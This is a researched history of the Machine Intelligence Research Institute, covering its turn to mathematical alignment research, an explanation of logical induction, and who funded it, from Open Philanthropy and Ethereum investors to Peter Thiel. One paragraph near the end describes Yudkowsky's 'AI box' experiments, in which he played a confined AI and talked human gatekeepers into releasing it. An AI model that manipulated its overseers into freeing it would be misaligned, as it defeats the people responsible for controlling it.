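# Individual and community donors who funded MIRI's mathematical alignment research

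## What was MIRI, and what mathematics did its donors pay for?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, funded by gifts and grants. Its staff believe that AI systems more capable than people could cause human extinction, and for most of its history they have looked for ways to prevent that. From 2013 its main work was mathematics, specifically theorems about how an ideal reasoner should form beliefs and make decisions. Its researchers thought the designers of such AI systems would one day need these theorems. MIRI called this research agent foundations, where an "agent" is anything that acts on the world in pursuit of goals.

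### From building an AI to proving theorems

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded the organisation in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. They named it the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), after the hypothetical moment when machines begin to outthink people. In its early tax filings, the institute said its purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. MIRI wrote in a 2024 strategy update that the founders wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think that assumption was completely wrong. Around 2003 the institute turned to what researchers now call the alignment problem, the problem of making a very capable AI system pursue the goals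 its makers intend.

Between 2006 and 2012, MIRI worked mostly on changing how people thought. It ran the Singularity Summit, an annual public conference that began at Stanford University in May 2006 and later alternated between California and New York. During the same years, Yudkowsky wrote several hundred essays on probability, cognitive bias and clear thinking, at first on Overcoming Bias, a blog that the economist Robin Hanson had started. In February 2009 he used them to start a discussion site, LessWrong. The readers and writers whom the essays and the site attracted became known as the rationalist community. They shared a habit of putting numbers on their beliefs, and many of them took from Yudkowsky the view that advanced AI was the most important problem in the world.

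The tie to MIRI was close from the start. In 2003 Yudkowsky already hoped that a book on rationality would attract the very bright programmers he wanted to hire, and in 2009 the institute described LessWrong as "a key venue for SIAI recruitment". According to Timelines, which doesn't name them, several of MIRI's larger donors first encountered it through Yudkowsky's *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long fan fiction he published in instalments from 2010 to 2015. So a good part of the later money came from an audience that MIRI had helped to create and that had learned from its founder how to think about the risk.

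MIRI turned to mathematics over a few months. In December 2012 Singularity University, a Californian education business, bought the Summit, and MIRI agreed to change its name to avoid confusion between the two organizations. MIRI (2013) announced the new name on 30 January. The Center for Applied Rationality, a separate nonprofit, took over rationality training. In April MIRI (2013) said it planned to do less public outreach and prioritize mathematical research on "Friendly AI".

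MIRI gave practical reasons for focusing on mathematics. Institutes at Oxford and Cambridge had begun to speak publicly about AI risk, with more prestige than MIRI had. Few people could do good research on strategy, meaning how AI will develop and what might help, so it was hard to buy. Mathematicians, however, could work on a clearly stated problem without sharing MIRI's opinions about the future. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers read and commented on one of MIRI's draft results within hours of its being posted. Mathematical research was also cheap to try, since a workshop for a handful of mathematicians cost about $5,000. The first workshop, held in November 2012 with four participants, had produced a new probabilistic logic.

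In October 2013, Yudkowsky told a large grantmaker that the strategy was to bring together people who could map the remaining theoretical problems, "and find enough money to fund them", according to Open Philanthropy's record of the meeting, *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy*. MIRI's output soon reflected the change. According to its *2013 in Review*, the institute published roughly as much Friendly AI research that year as in all earlier years combined, though the earlier total was perhaps small because MIRI had spent so long on conferences.

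In 2017 MIRI added a second line of work alongside agent foundations. Its researchers began writing software, much of it in the programming language Haskell, to test their intuitions and to look for more transparent foundations for machine learning. MIRI kept most of the new work private, and by the end of 2020 its leaders had lost hope in it. From 2023 the institute put policy and public communication first. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, and by the end of that year the institute had one team for communications, one for governance and only a little technical research. Soares is now a public figure. In *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*, a profile in *Fortune*, Gioino (2026) reported that he has stopped saving for retirement because he thinks humanity will more likely than not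 be gone within ten years.

Donations to MIRI funded different work at different times. By the institute's own 2024 account, a gift in 2008 went mainly towards building a community, a gift in 2015 paid for mathematics, and a gift in 2019 was split between mathematics and software that the donor could not see. MIRI (2025) oversimplifies this history when it describes the whole period from 2000 to about 2022 as technical research.

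### A worked example: betting on the digits of pi

MIRI's *2013 in review strategic and expository research* (2014) described the organization's general method as turning philosophical problems into precise mathematical ones, then developing those into engineering problems. The best-known product of the mathematical step is logical induction, which *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presented as a partial solution to an old puzzle about probability.

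Someone who has not computed the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi would sensibly give a probability of about 10% to the statement that it is a 7. Standard probability theory does not allow that answer. If the statement is true, it follows logically from any other statement, including 1 + 1 = 2, and a conclusion must be at least as probable as whatever implies it. A perfect reasoner must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. The theory does not account for reasoners that haven't done the calculation yet, and every real reasoner, human or machine, is in that position most of the time.

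Garrabrant and colleagues replaced the perfect reasoner with a market. Each mathematical statement becomes a share worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Every day the reasoner posts prices, which are its probabilities for the statements, so a price of 10 cents means 10%. Meanwhile, a slow theorem prover adds to a list of proved statements. On day *n* the list might hold every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most *n* characters. The reasoner's task is to get the prices right well before the proofs arrive.

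The reasoner's opponents are traders, computer programs that read the prices each day and respond with orders to buy and sell. Each trader must be efficient, meaning that its running time on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. Its orders must also vary continuously with the prices, so that a tiny change in price never causes a sudden jump from buying to selling.

A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices no efficient trader can exploit. On any given day, a trader's cash and shares have a total value under each way of labelling statements true or false that respects the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the prover's list so far. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days and all such labellings, never drop below some fixed floor but have no ceiling. This means the trader can make unlimited profit while risking only a limited amount.

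Suppose a reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. Once the prover lists the statement, each share is worth $1, so every further purchase brings a certain gain of 50 cents. The most the trader could have lost stops growing that day, but its profit keeps growing forever, so the reasoner is not a logical inductor.

A similar argument applies to the digits of pi. Suppose there is an endless series of statements, each claiming that some digit is a 7, and the digits are too far out for anyone to compute in time. If the reasoner kept pricing these statements at 6 cents, a trader could buy shares in them, limiting its risk by never holding more than a fixed number of unsettled ones. About one in ten pays out, so each 6-cent share would return 10 cents on average, and the trader's profits would grow without limit. If the price stayed at 15 cents, a trader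 could make money by selling. A logical inductor cannot leave either opportunity open indefinitely, so its prices for such statements must approach 10 cents. This result assumes that no efficient method predicts these digits better than chance. Once someone computes a digit, the price of the statement about it moves to 0 or to $1.

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) gave the general form of the argument in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*. If an efficient program can detect a pattern in mathematics, a trader could profit from that pattern, so the prices must come to reflect it.

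The main theorem is that such a market exists and that a computer could in principle run it. The construction relies on the continuity rule. If a trader buys at one price and sells at another, and its orders change smoothly with the price, then at some price in between it does nothing. The algorithm merges the traders into a single combined trader, includes more of them each day, and posts the prices at which the combined trader would not trade. The continuity rule also avoids a paradox about a statement that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. A trader that could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would leave the statement with no stable price, and the rule excludes such traders.

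Garrabrant and colleagues listed 17 properties that philosophers and mathematicians had wanted a good reasoner to have in this situation. They designed their algorithm to have two of them, being computable and being impossible to exploit in practice, and proved that ten more follow. For example, its probabilities converge over time, and in the limit they obey the ordinary laws of probability. It also never becomes permanently certain about a statement that can be neither proved nor disproved. Specialists were impressed that so much followed from one simple condition, and *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls the result the "crown jewel" of research on the subject.

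### Why the theorem does not make an AI system safe

Logical induction concerns a reasoner's beliefs, not its goals or actions. A system with excellent beliefs about arithmetic could still pursue any goal. The algorithm is also unusable as it stands. Garrabrant and colleagues wrote that it has "abysmal runtime" and called their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Most of its guarantees hold only in the long run, with no computable limit on how long that is. It also has no way to focus computation on the questions that matter for a decision.

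The researchers hoped for a less direct benefit. Practical AI systems use shortcuts, and the researchers thought engineers would find it easier to make such systems reliable if they could relate the shortcuts to an ideal method that provably behaves well. Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s offered a precedent. No computer can run Solomonoff's method, but its basic pattern of consulting many predictors, rewarding the accurate ones and penalising complexity is now common in machine learning. The researchers left open the empirical question of whether logical induction would lead to practical methods in a similar way.

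MIRI described its whole programme in the same way. In MIRI's *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, Soares wrote that solutions to these problems were meant to clear up confusion about what terms such as "optimization" and "alignment" mean, so that later developers could see the problem properly. They were never meant to show directly how to build a safe system. He called this "deconfusion". Yudkowsky compared the situation to people trying to land on the Moon before anyone had discovered Newton's mechanics. By the standard of deconfusion, Soares claimed rather little for logical induction. He wrote that it gave "at least a clue" to why people use words like "probably" when they talk about mathematics.

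The other main public results are similar. The 2013 work on tiling agents studies AI systems that design their own successors. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb makes it hard for a system that reasons by formal proof to trust a successor as powerful as itself. Under functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares set out in 2017, an agent should choose as if it were fixing the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs, including inside someone else's prediction of the agent. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys the obstacles to describing an agent that is part of the world it acts on and whose own parts may work against each other.

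### What a donor could check

In this history, a checkable result is a theorem, paper or system that an outsider can examine to judge whether the research is advancing. *Logical Induction* is the clearest one MIRI produced. A competent logician can check the proofs and see which of the 17 properties the algorithm has. Whether the result leads to a safer future depends on MIRI's argument about which confusions stand in the way, and no proof settles that argument.

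The difficulty was greater because MIRI could not test its theorems on the systems they were meant for, which did not yet exist. *MIRI posts its technical research agenda* shows that the agenda, written by Benja Fallenstein and Soares, starts from the premise that progress in AI will one day lead to systems far more intelligent than people. MIRI could instead have tried to make the AI systems of the day measurably more robust, but it declined on principle because Soares thought that a powerful system built along the same lines would be too opaque to align, however well such work went. He conceded that the evidence of progress was, for the time being, mostly abstract argument, with only weak support from demonstrations. MIRI graded its progress each year on a five-point scale, but its own researchers assigned the marks.

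Mathematics was still easier to check than MIRI's earlier outreach and philosophy, and this was part of its appeal in 2013. Soares could also point to Michael Faraday, who filled hundreds of pages with observations on electricity and magnetism before James Clerk Maxwell reduced them to a few equations. If the research took that long, a donor who saw no practical use after five years would have learned very little about whether it would succeed.

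## How much of the money came from individuals, and how few were they?

MIRI's public records show about $35 million from individuals, more than twice what Open Philanthropy, its largest institutional funder, has given. Half of that $35 million came from two people MIRI has not named.

### The largest donors

MIRI's *Top Contributors*, updated on 30 April 2026, lists lifetime totals for everyone who has given $5,000 or more and wants to be recognised, so it omits anonymous donors. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* ranks donors of $500,000 or more but doesn't give amounts. An anonymous investor in the cryptocurrency Ethereum ranks first. The table below combines the two pages and takes the anonymous amounts from MIRI's announcements.

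| Donor | Who they are | Lifetime total |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous Ethereum investor | Gave in 2018 and 2021 | about $16.6M |
| Open Philanthropy | Grantmaker | $15.93M |
| Vitalik Buterin | Inventor of Ethereum | $5.41M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | Intermediary fund | $3.37M |
| Jaan Tallinn | Developer of Skype | $1.63M |
| Thiel Foundation | Foundation of PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel | $1.63M |
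| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) | Intermediary fund | $1.10M |
| A different anonymous Ethereum investor | Gave in 2017 | at least $1.01M |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Grantmaking fund | $0.79M |
| Jed McCaleb | Developer of Ripple and Stellar, two payment networks | $0.77M |
| Loren Merritt | Developer of video software | $0.75M |
| Edwin Evans | Company founder and MIRI board member | $0.64M |
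| Richard Schwall | Founder of a charity, Saving Humanity from Homo Sapiens | $0.57M |
| Blake Borgeson | Computational biologist and MIRI board member | $0.51M |

A third anonymous Ethereum investor gave in 2026. MIRI ranks this person between Buterin and Tallinn, which suggests a gift between $1.6M and $5.4M.

MIRI has given conflicting accounts of whether its top donor also made a $1.01M gift in 2017. *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) announced a gift of cryptocurrency that MIRI had sold for $15,592,829, and said the same person had made the 2017 gift. *Transparency and Financials* attributes the 2017 gift to someone else. The second account is probably right, because MIRI's review of 2018 recorded $1.02M from a donor it called "Anonymous Ethereum Investor #2". Either way, the top donor gave about $16.6M in total, more than Open Philanthropy.

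The lifetime totals also include recent money that had nothing to do with mathematics. In October 2025, MIRI's *Top Contributors* listed Open Philanthropy at $14.76M and Tallinn at $1.09M, so they gave about $1.2M and $0.5M more, respectively, over the next six months, long after MIRI had turned to policy and communication. The October version did not list SFF among its leading donors, although a total of $3.4M would have ranked it third. Either most of that money is new or MIRI had left it out before.

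### Did individuals give more than Open Philanthropy?

The eight individuals named in the table gave $11.9M together, counting the Thiel Foundation as Thiel. *Top Contributors* also lists about 165 other people and couples, who gave $5.8M. That makes $17.7M from named individuals, compared with $15.9M from Open Philanthropy. The anonymous gifts of 2017, 2018 and 2021 add $17.6M, bringing the individual total to about $35.3M. Without the 2021 gift, individuals would still have given almost $4M more than Open Philanthropy.

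Adding these sums together can count matching money twice, because MIRI includes "matching funds leveraged" in each donor's total. For example, if a programmer gives $1,000 during a fundraiser in which Tallinn matches every dollar, MIRI receives $2,000 but may credit $2,000 to the programmer and another $1,000 to Tallinn. Tallinn and Evans funded such a match together in the winter of 2010–11, up to $125,000, according to Timelines, and Thiel had funded one five years earlier.

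The largest entries seem to be free of double counting. Open Philanthropy's October 2025 total is within $1,800 of the sum of five grants it made between 2016 and 2020. Double counting is more likely to affect donors in the middle of the list, and the 2017 figures show a trace of it. That year, three professional poker players gave $295,899 in a match they ran with Raising for Effective Giving, a charity that raises money in the poker world. MIRI lists only $204,167 for the charity and doesn't list the players, so it probably credited part of their money to the donors they matched. Double counting could account for much of the $1.8M lead that named individuals have over Open Philanthropy, but not for much of the lead of more than $19M that individuals have when anonymous gifts are included.

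Individuals supplied somewhat more than half of MIRI's funding during its years of mathematical research, though SFF's share in those years is uncertain. From 2013 to 2020, MIRI received about $30M in contributions and grants. Open Philanthropy had paid roughly $10M of its grants by the end of 2020, about a third of the total. BERI, the Long-Term Future Fund and a few other organisations gave perhaps $2M.

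### Receipts by year

MIRI has accepted donations since April 2001, but usable figures start in 2010. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* lists the amounts MIRI reported to the IRS for each year through 2024. The 2025 figure comes from the latest audited accounts, MIRI's *Financial Statements*.

| Year | Contributions and grants | Known sources |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $0.76M | |
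| 2011 | $0.66M | |
| 2012 | $1.01M | |
| 2013 | $1.33M | One gift from McCaleb made up a third |
| 2014 | $1.24M | |
| 2015 | $1.58M | |
| 2016 | $2.28M | First Open Philanthropy grant, $0.5M |
| 2017 | $5.85M | Open Philanthropy 21%, cryptocurrency 42% |
| 2018 | $5.52M | Open Philanthropy 27%, cryptocurrency 23% |
| 2019 | $4.55M | |
| 2020 | $7.63M | |
| 2021 | $25.77M | Two cryptocurrency gifts made up almost four-fifths |
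| 2022 | $1.60M | |
| 2023 | $1.20M | Grants $0.92M, other contributions $0.28M |
| 2024 | $0.60M | Grants $0.42M, other contributions $0.17M |
| 2025 | $2.29M | Grants $0.82M, other contributions $1.47M |

The percentages for 2017 and 2018 are based on MIRI's own annual totals, which differ slightly from the filings. MIRI counted $5,849,500 from 745 contributors in 2017, two and a half times its 2016 total. Six sources gave two-thirds of the 2017 money: Open Philanthropy, an anonymous Ethereum investor, Buterin, an early cryptocurrency holder named Christian Calderon, the poker players, and BERI. The other donors, well over 700 of them, gave about $2M.

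In 2018, MIRI raised just over $5.1M from 637 contributors. The number of contributors fell mostly because there were 27% fewer new donors, while the number of returning donors kept growing. Funding was again concentrated in a few sources, with Open Philanthropy, one anonymous investor and the Long-Term Future Fund together giving $2.95M, or 58% of the total.

Open Philanthropy became more important over the next two years. When MIRI announced the largest of the five grants, it expected Open Philanthropy's money to cover roughly 60% of its 2020 and 2021 budgets (MIRI 2020). The two cryptocurrency gifts of May 2021 then brought in about $20M, and 2021 accounts for 42% of everything MIRI received between 2010 and 2024.

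A year's receipts are a poor guide to who paid for that year's work. The anonymous donor of 2021 allowed MIRI to spend at most $2.5M of the gift in each year from 2021 to 2024, with the remainder available in 2025. That limit equaled more than a third of MIRI's spending in each of the first four years. Receipts were low from 2022 to 2024, but MIRI still spent between $5.3M and $6.9M a year, much of it from this earlier gift. The gift was the largest in MIRI's history, but it paid for less mathematical research than its size suggests, because more than $10M of it only became available from 2023 onwards, when MIRI had already put policy and communication ahead of research.

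### How few people gave most of it

Open Philanthropy, the anonymous donor of 2018 and 2021, and Buterin supplied about 60% of all MIRI's contributions and grants from 2010 to 2024. Since a single gift could distort that figure, an ordinary fundraiser with many donors is a useful comparison. The best documented one, in December 2017, raised $2,504,625 from 358 donors, and MIRI published the number of donors in several size bands.

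| Size of gift | Donors | Amount | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over $50,000 | 5, counting the poker players as one | $1,590,796 | 64% |
| $5,000–$50,000 | 42 | $631,595 | 25% |
| $500–$5,000 | 75 | $113,556 | 5% |
| Under $500, and other money | about 235 | at most $168,678 | 7% |

The top row is the sum of the large gifts MIRI described individually, and the bottom row is the remainder. The remainder may include some of the $100,000 or more that employers gave to match their staff's donations, so the smallest donors probably gave less than 7%.

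About 47 of the donors, or 13%, gave 89% of the money. The 42 people in the second row gave about $15,000 each on average. Few salaried people could give that much in a month without planning for it. The 75 in the row below gave about $1,500 each, and without their gifts MIRI would still have raised almost twice its highest target of $1.25M.

To keep its status under US tax law, a public charity must show that its support is broad, normally by drawing at least a third of it from the public over five years. A private donor's gifts count as public support only up to 2% of the charity's total support, while money from other public charities counts in full. In MIRI's *Form 990* (2025), its tax return for 2024, the public share for 2020 to 2024 is 66.13%. Total support was $18.1M, so the cap was about $361,000 per donor, and MIRI excluded the $4.4M that donors gave above it.

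The two-thirds figure makes MIRI's funding look more widely spread than it was. Under the tax form's instructions, charities leave out "unusual grants", and MIRI entered $5.3M for 2021 instead of the $25.8M it received. The difference, $20,463,456, exactly equals Buterin's gift plus the anonymous one at the value MIRI first recorded, before it sold the tokens at a loss. With both gifts included, the public share would have been between 33% and 46%, depending on how many other donors exceeded the cap. MIRI followed the instructions, which exclude such grants so that a charity doesn't lose its status because of one windfall. But the percentage is a legal test, and part of the "public" money may have come from a few rich people through other charities.

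### In what sense was MIRI community funded?

The description is fair by number of donors. An earlier version of MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists 4,488 lifetime contributors as of November 2024. The count reached 4,596 by October 2025 and 4,813 by April 2026, and a later copy of *Top Contributors* lists 4,872. Fewer than 200 of them appear by name.

The named donors and the three anonymous gifts up to 2021 add up to about $57M, and MIRI received about $64M from 2010 to 2025. The difference of about $7M roughly indicates what the 4,600 or so unlisted contributors gave. It is inexact because some of the named donors' money came before 2010 or after 2025, and some unlisted people gave more than $5,000 but preferred not to appear. If the unlisted contributors gave $6M or a little more, they and the 165 smaller named donors together provided about a fifth of the money, perhaps a quarter.

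Community donations mattered more in the early years than this average suggests. In 2010 and 2011, MIRI received around $700,000 a year, so a few dozen people giving $5,000 each could pay for a large part of its work. By 2020 its expenses were $7.7M, and the same donations would have covered about 3% of them.

Many of MIRI's community donors had ties to the organisation. Evans and Borgeson gave more than $1.1M between them and sat on the board. At least six people who have worked for MIRI also donated, including Soares, who gave $33,230. So did well-known rationalist writers such as Scott Siskind ($45,500) and Zvi Mowshowitz ($25,010). These donors were close enough to MIRI to know its researchers personally, so they had information that a stranger lacked but were less independent judges of the work.

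The totals show that several thousand LessWrong readers did not pay for most of the mathematical research, but they can't show whether some projects went ahead only because of small donors. A gift of $1,000 in 2011 may have done more for MIRI's survival than $100,000 did in 2021.

### Individuals behind the institutions

The table of donors separates individuals from institutions, but some of the institutions get their money mainly from one or two people. Open Philanthropy has professional staff, but its money comes mainly from a married couple, Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, through their foundation Good Ventures. The Thiel Foundation is also a separate legal entity, but its money comes from one man, Peter Thiel.

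SFF and BERI have passed on money from Tallinn and others, so Tallinn's true total is between $1.6M, if none of their $4.5M was his, and $6.1M, if all of it was. A total of $6.1M would put him above Buterin as the largest named individual, but his total is unlikely to be that high because SFF also distributed other people's money. For example, Longterm Wiki's *General Support of AI Impacts* records an $82,000 grant from McCaleb in SFF's first funding round of 2021.

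MIRI received that grant on behalf of AI Impacts, a separate project that studies how AI may develop, so not all the money MIRI received was for its own work. Good Ventures' *AI Impacts* records another $50,000 that reached the project through MIRI in 2020. At the end of 2024, MIRI still held $166,395 for the project. These sums are small compared with MIRI's totals, but they make exact comparisons between donors unreliable.

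The most confusing case is Open Philanthropy's 2020 grant, which Open Philanthropy lists at $7,703,750 and which was the largest institutional grant MIRI had received by then. According to MIRI's corrected announcement, $1.46M of it, almost a fifth, came from other funders, whom MIRI did not name. MIRI had first announced that this money came through a new partnership with Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, but Open Philanthropy decided not to go ahead with the partnership. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives the foundation's own part as $6,243,750, exactly $1.46M less than the full grant, which fits the correction. On this evidence, Delo should not be counted among MIRI's donors.

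Classifying donors by who decided that MIRI should have the money is more informative than classifying them by whose fortune it came from. Tracing each dollar back to a fortune would make nearly all the large donors individuals, including Open Philanthropy, so the distinction would no longer be useful. Thiel's foundation counts as an individual donor because it served one man's giving. Open Philanthropy counts as an institution because a committee set the size of its 2020 grant. SFF and BERI form a separate group because a rich person supplied the money, but other people often helped choose where it went.

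| Type of donor | Who belongs to it | Known total |
|---|---|---|
| Large individual donors, $500,000 or more | Eight named people, including Thiel through his foundation, and two anonymous investors up to 2021 | $29.5M |
| Community donors | All other individuals, named or not | $5.8M from those named, perhaps $6M or more from the rest |
| Intermediary funds | SFF and BERI | $4.5M |
| Institutions | Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk | $17.1M |

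The table leaves out about $0.5M from companies, small foundations and Raising for Effective Giving. It also leaves out the anonymous gift of 2026, whose size MIRI has not published. The term "community donor" describes how much a person gave, whether or not they read LessWrong. Some large donors had closer ties to the rationalist community than many small donors did.

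## Why did Peter Thiel fund the institute, and why did he stop?

Peter Thiel and his foundation gave MIRI about $1.6 million over roughly a decade, probably most of it before the institute made mathematics its main work. He has since described the people he funded as enemies of technology who changed after he backed them. The record only partly supports his account, because Yudkowsky was already warning about AI when Thiel first donated.

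### The Atkinses backed an attempt to build AI

Yudkowsky's co-founders, Brian and Sabine Atkins, paid for the institute's start, before Thiel began funding it. The best evidence of what they thought they were backing is the institute's own description of its work. When it gained tax-exempt status in April 2001, Yudkowsky's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* listed its subjects as "seed AI" (AI designed to understand and rewrite itself), "Friendly AI" (goals that would make such a system benevolent), and the Singularity. That July the institute began developing a programming language called Flare to help create this AI, but cancelled it in 2003.

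So the Atkinses were paying for an engineering project. The founders expected to build the machine themselves soon, and safety was one of the design requirements.

It is unclear how much the couple gave. *SIAI* (2011), a LessWrong reader's examination of the institute's tax returns, shows that the institute paid Yudkowsky through research grants from 2002 to 2005. According to the returns, no public funds went into these grants because he was also an officer. The Atkinses are the most likely source of the money, though this is an inference. The institute was tiny, with about $32,000 at the end of 2004.

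### How Thiel became the main outside donor

The institute appointed Tyler Emerson as executive director in March 2004. In February 2005 it moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area, where Thiel was based. Thiel had made tens of millions of dollars when eBay bought PayPal in 2002 and had since become the first outside investor in Facebook. Timelines lists gaining him as a donor among the main events of Emerson's tenure.

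A month before Thiel's first known gift, an encyclopedia entry, *Yudkowsky* (2005), said the institute planned to develop a theory of Friendly AI and then turn it into software. The institute believed that the future would depend heavily on how the first AI to exceed human intelligence was built, and that a reliably altruistic one offered the best hope against disease, poverty and hunger. A donor could see both danger and the prospect of utopia in these beliefs.

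On 20 December 2005 Thiel offered to match donations up to $100,000, about three times what the institute had held a year earlier. By 19 February 2006 other donors had given enough to receive the full match. Six days before the deadline Thiel joined the advisory board, and in May he, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the institute held the first Singularity Summit. Donations to the institute rose sharply that year, and it began to pay its officers salaries instead of grants.

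In 2007 Thiel gave another $125,000. Robert Zahra gave $123,000 and Brian Cartmell gave $75,000, and the three gifts made up most of the institute's donations that year. The reader who examined the returns had expected "a broad donor base of small donations" and admitted being badly wrong. Thiel's gift alone would have covered the 2007 Summit, which cost $101,577.

Thiel also kept supporting the institute after it discovered in November 2009 that it had lost $118,803 to theft, nearly as much as he gave in 2007. The board's membership changed, and its members began monitoring the bank accounts. A year later Thiel was publicly asking other rich people to give to the institute.

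### What Thiel said he was paying for

He made that appeal in late 2010, at an event in San Francisco called "Breakthrough Philanthropy". Xconomy's *Peter Thiel Challenges Silicon Valley’s Wealthy to Back “Breakthrough” Philanthropic Causes* reported that about 200 people heard five-minute presentations from eight organisations. Thiel's foundation promised to match each guest's gifts until New Year's Day, up to $1,000 per organisation. MIRI could therefore have received at most about $200,000 from the foundation, if every guest had given it the full $1,000.

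Thiel's speech is the clearest statement of his motives from the years when he was giving. He distinguished "extensive" technology, which copies things that already work, from "intensive" technology, which makes the best things dramatically better. He accepted that the eight groups might sound "really weird and really strange" to outsiders, but he thought anything truly new would, and he didn't consider that a reason to refuse funding.

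This is an argument for backing unusual projects in general, and it applies equally well to the group trying to reverse ageing and the one planning independent cities at sea, which were also on stage that night. MIRI also received less than one anti-ageing organisation, the Methuselah Mouse Prize foundation. Inside Philanthropy's *Thiel Foundation* puts the foundation's giving at $1.627 million to MIRI and $3.5 million to Methuselah.

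Thiel may also have valued the institute as a source of contacts and ideas. The journalist Keach Hagey, in *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, traces some of Thiel's early AI investments to Yudkowsky's influence, including Thiel's connection with DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google later bought. If so, the $1.6 million helped give Thiel an early view of a very valuable industry, though this doesn't show that he gave the money for that reason.

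### Did Thiel pay for the mathematics?

The $1.627 million is hard to date. ProPublica's *The Thiel Foundation* lists the foundation's tax returns from 2005 onwards, but its yearly summaries do not break down spending by recipient. Other records give dates for these gifts.

| When | Gift | MIRI's main activity |
|---|---|---|
| December 2005 to February 2006 | $100,000 in matching money | Friendly AI and outreach |
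| 2007 | $125,000 | Summit and outreach |
| Late 2010 | Match of up to $1,000 per guest | Summit, LessWrong and outreach |
| 2014 | $250,000 grant | Mathematics |

The three known amounts come to $475,000, less than a third of the total. The 2014 grant appears in the Thiel Foundation's *Return of Private Foundation* (2015). It equals the maximum Thiel had promised in matching funds the previous winter, so it probably fulfilled that promise rather than being a further gift.

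If the foundation made no other gifts after MIRI turned to mathematics in April 2013, about $1.38 million, or 85% of the total, came before then. Timelines says that Thiel's support lasted until 2015, so there may have been other late gifts. But even if the foundation gave $250,000 in each of 2013, 2014 and 2015, more than half of the total, $877,000, came earlier. The early share would be even larger if MIRI's total for the foundation leaves out what Thiel gave in his own name.

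The Singularity Institute planned some theoretical work in those early years. Its *Research Areas* (2011) listed a "Mathematical Theory of General Intelligence" first, to be built from probability theory and algorithmic information theory, the study of how briefly a computer program can describe something. But the same programme also covered software tools and the design of a working system. In practice much of the money went on conferences, salaries and recruitment, so Thiel mostly paid for the organisation that later did the mathematics.

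The 2014 grant is the exception, and it made up about a fifth of what MIRI received that year. But there is no sign that Thiel chose to fund the mathematics in particular. The foundation called the money a "Thiel Foundation General Grant", a label it also used for its gifts to the Seasteading Institute and the Ayn Rand Institute. The grant was the foundation's ninth-largest that year and about 3% of the $7.96 million it paid out.

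The same return lists $29,167 for Vitalik Buterin, then one of the young people Thiel paid to work on their own projects instead of attending college. Buterin later gave MIRI far more than Thiel did.

### The end of support, and Thiel's explanation

Thiel seems to have been on good terms with MIRI's circle until shortly before he stopped funding it. In 2013 he spoke at the first summit of effective altruism, a movement that studies how to do the most good with money and careers. A speaker biography from SMU, a university in Dallas, apparently written in 2014 or 2015, still listed him as a funder of "the artificial intelligence research of the Singularity Institute". MIRI had already dropped that name, so the line may have been old text.

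Thiel's foundation could have afforded another grant of $250,000. According to ProPublica, it spent $9.4 million on charitable purposes in 2015 and $9.7 million in 2016. Open Philanthropy's first grant to the institute came in 2016, too late to have made his money unnecessary. Thiel was also an early backer of OpenAI, which began at the end of 2015, and he may have preferred to fund people who were building AI, though this is a guess based on the timing.

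Thiel gave his own explanation in a January 2023 talk at the Oxford Union, and the blog post *Peter Thiel’s second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023) transcribes the passage. He recalled that the institute had "pushed a sort of accelerationist utopian technology", with a little care added. When he got back in touch with people he had known there, in 2015, they no longer seemed to him to be pushing AI as fast. He said the scene had become something like an "escapist Burning Man camp" and had shifted "from transhumanism", which seeks to overcome human limits through technology, "to Luddite", a term that comes from the English textile workers who smashed machines.

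Thiel said that an April 2022 post by Yudkowsky had finally confirmed his suspicion. In it, Yudkowsky wrote that humanity would not solve the alignment problem and should aim to "die with slightly more dignity". By Thiel's own account, he had only a suspicion in 2015, and he was describing it after reading the 2022 post.

### How well does that account fit the record?

As Thiel says, the institute set out to speed up AI, but by its own account it abandoned that goal around 2003, two years before his first known gift.

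Several of Yudkowsky's activities from that period are consistent with the date MIRI gives. In 2002 he began running "AI box" experiments, in which he played an AI locked inside a computer and tried to talk a human gatekeeper into letting it out. He succeeded in the first three, the last of which took place in August 2005, four months before Thiel's match. In 2005 he also wrote chapters for a book on global catastrophes, and the institute gave talks on AI and human extinction, including one at Stanford.

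Outsiders noticed the institute's emphasis on risk well before 2015. In June 2010, the charity evaluator GiveWell described the institute's mission as "lowering the risks associated with the creation of artificial intelligence" (*Singularity Summit*, 2010). Thiel put the institute on stage at his own event months later. In the Oxford talk, he remembered people saying around 2003 that AI was "kind of dangerous" and that they would have to work hard to make it friendly. He knew about the danger, but he seems to have liked the confidence that somebody would overcome it and build AI anyway.

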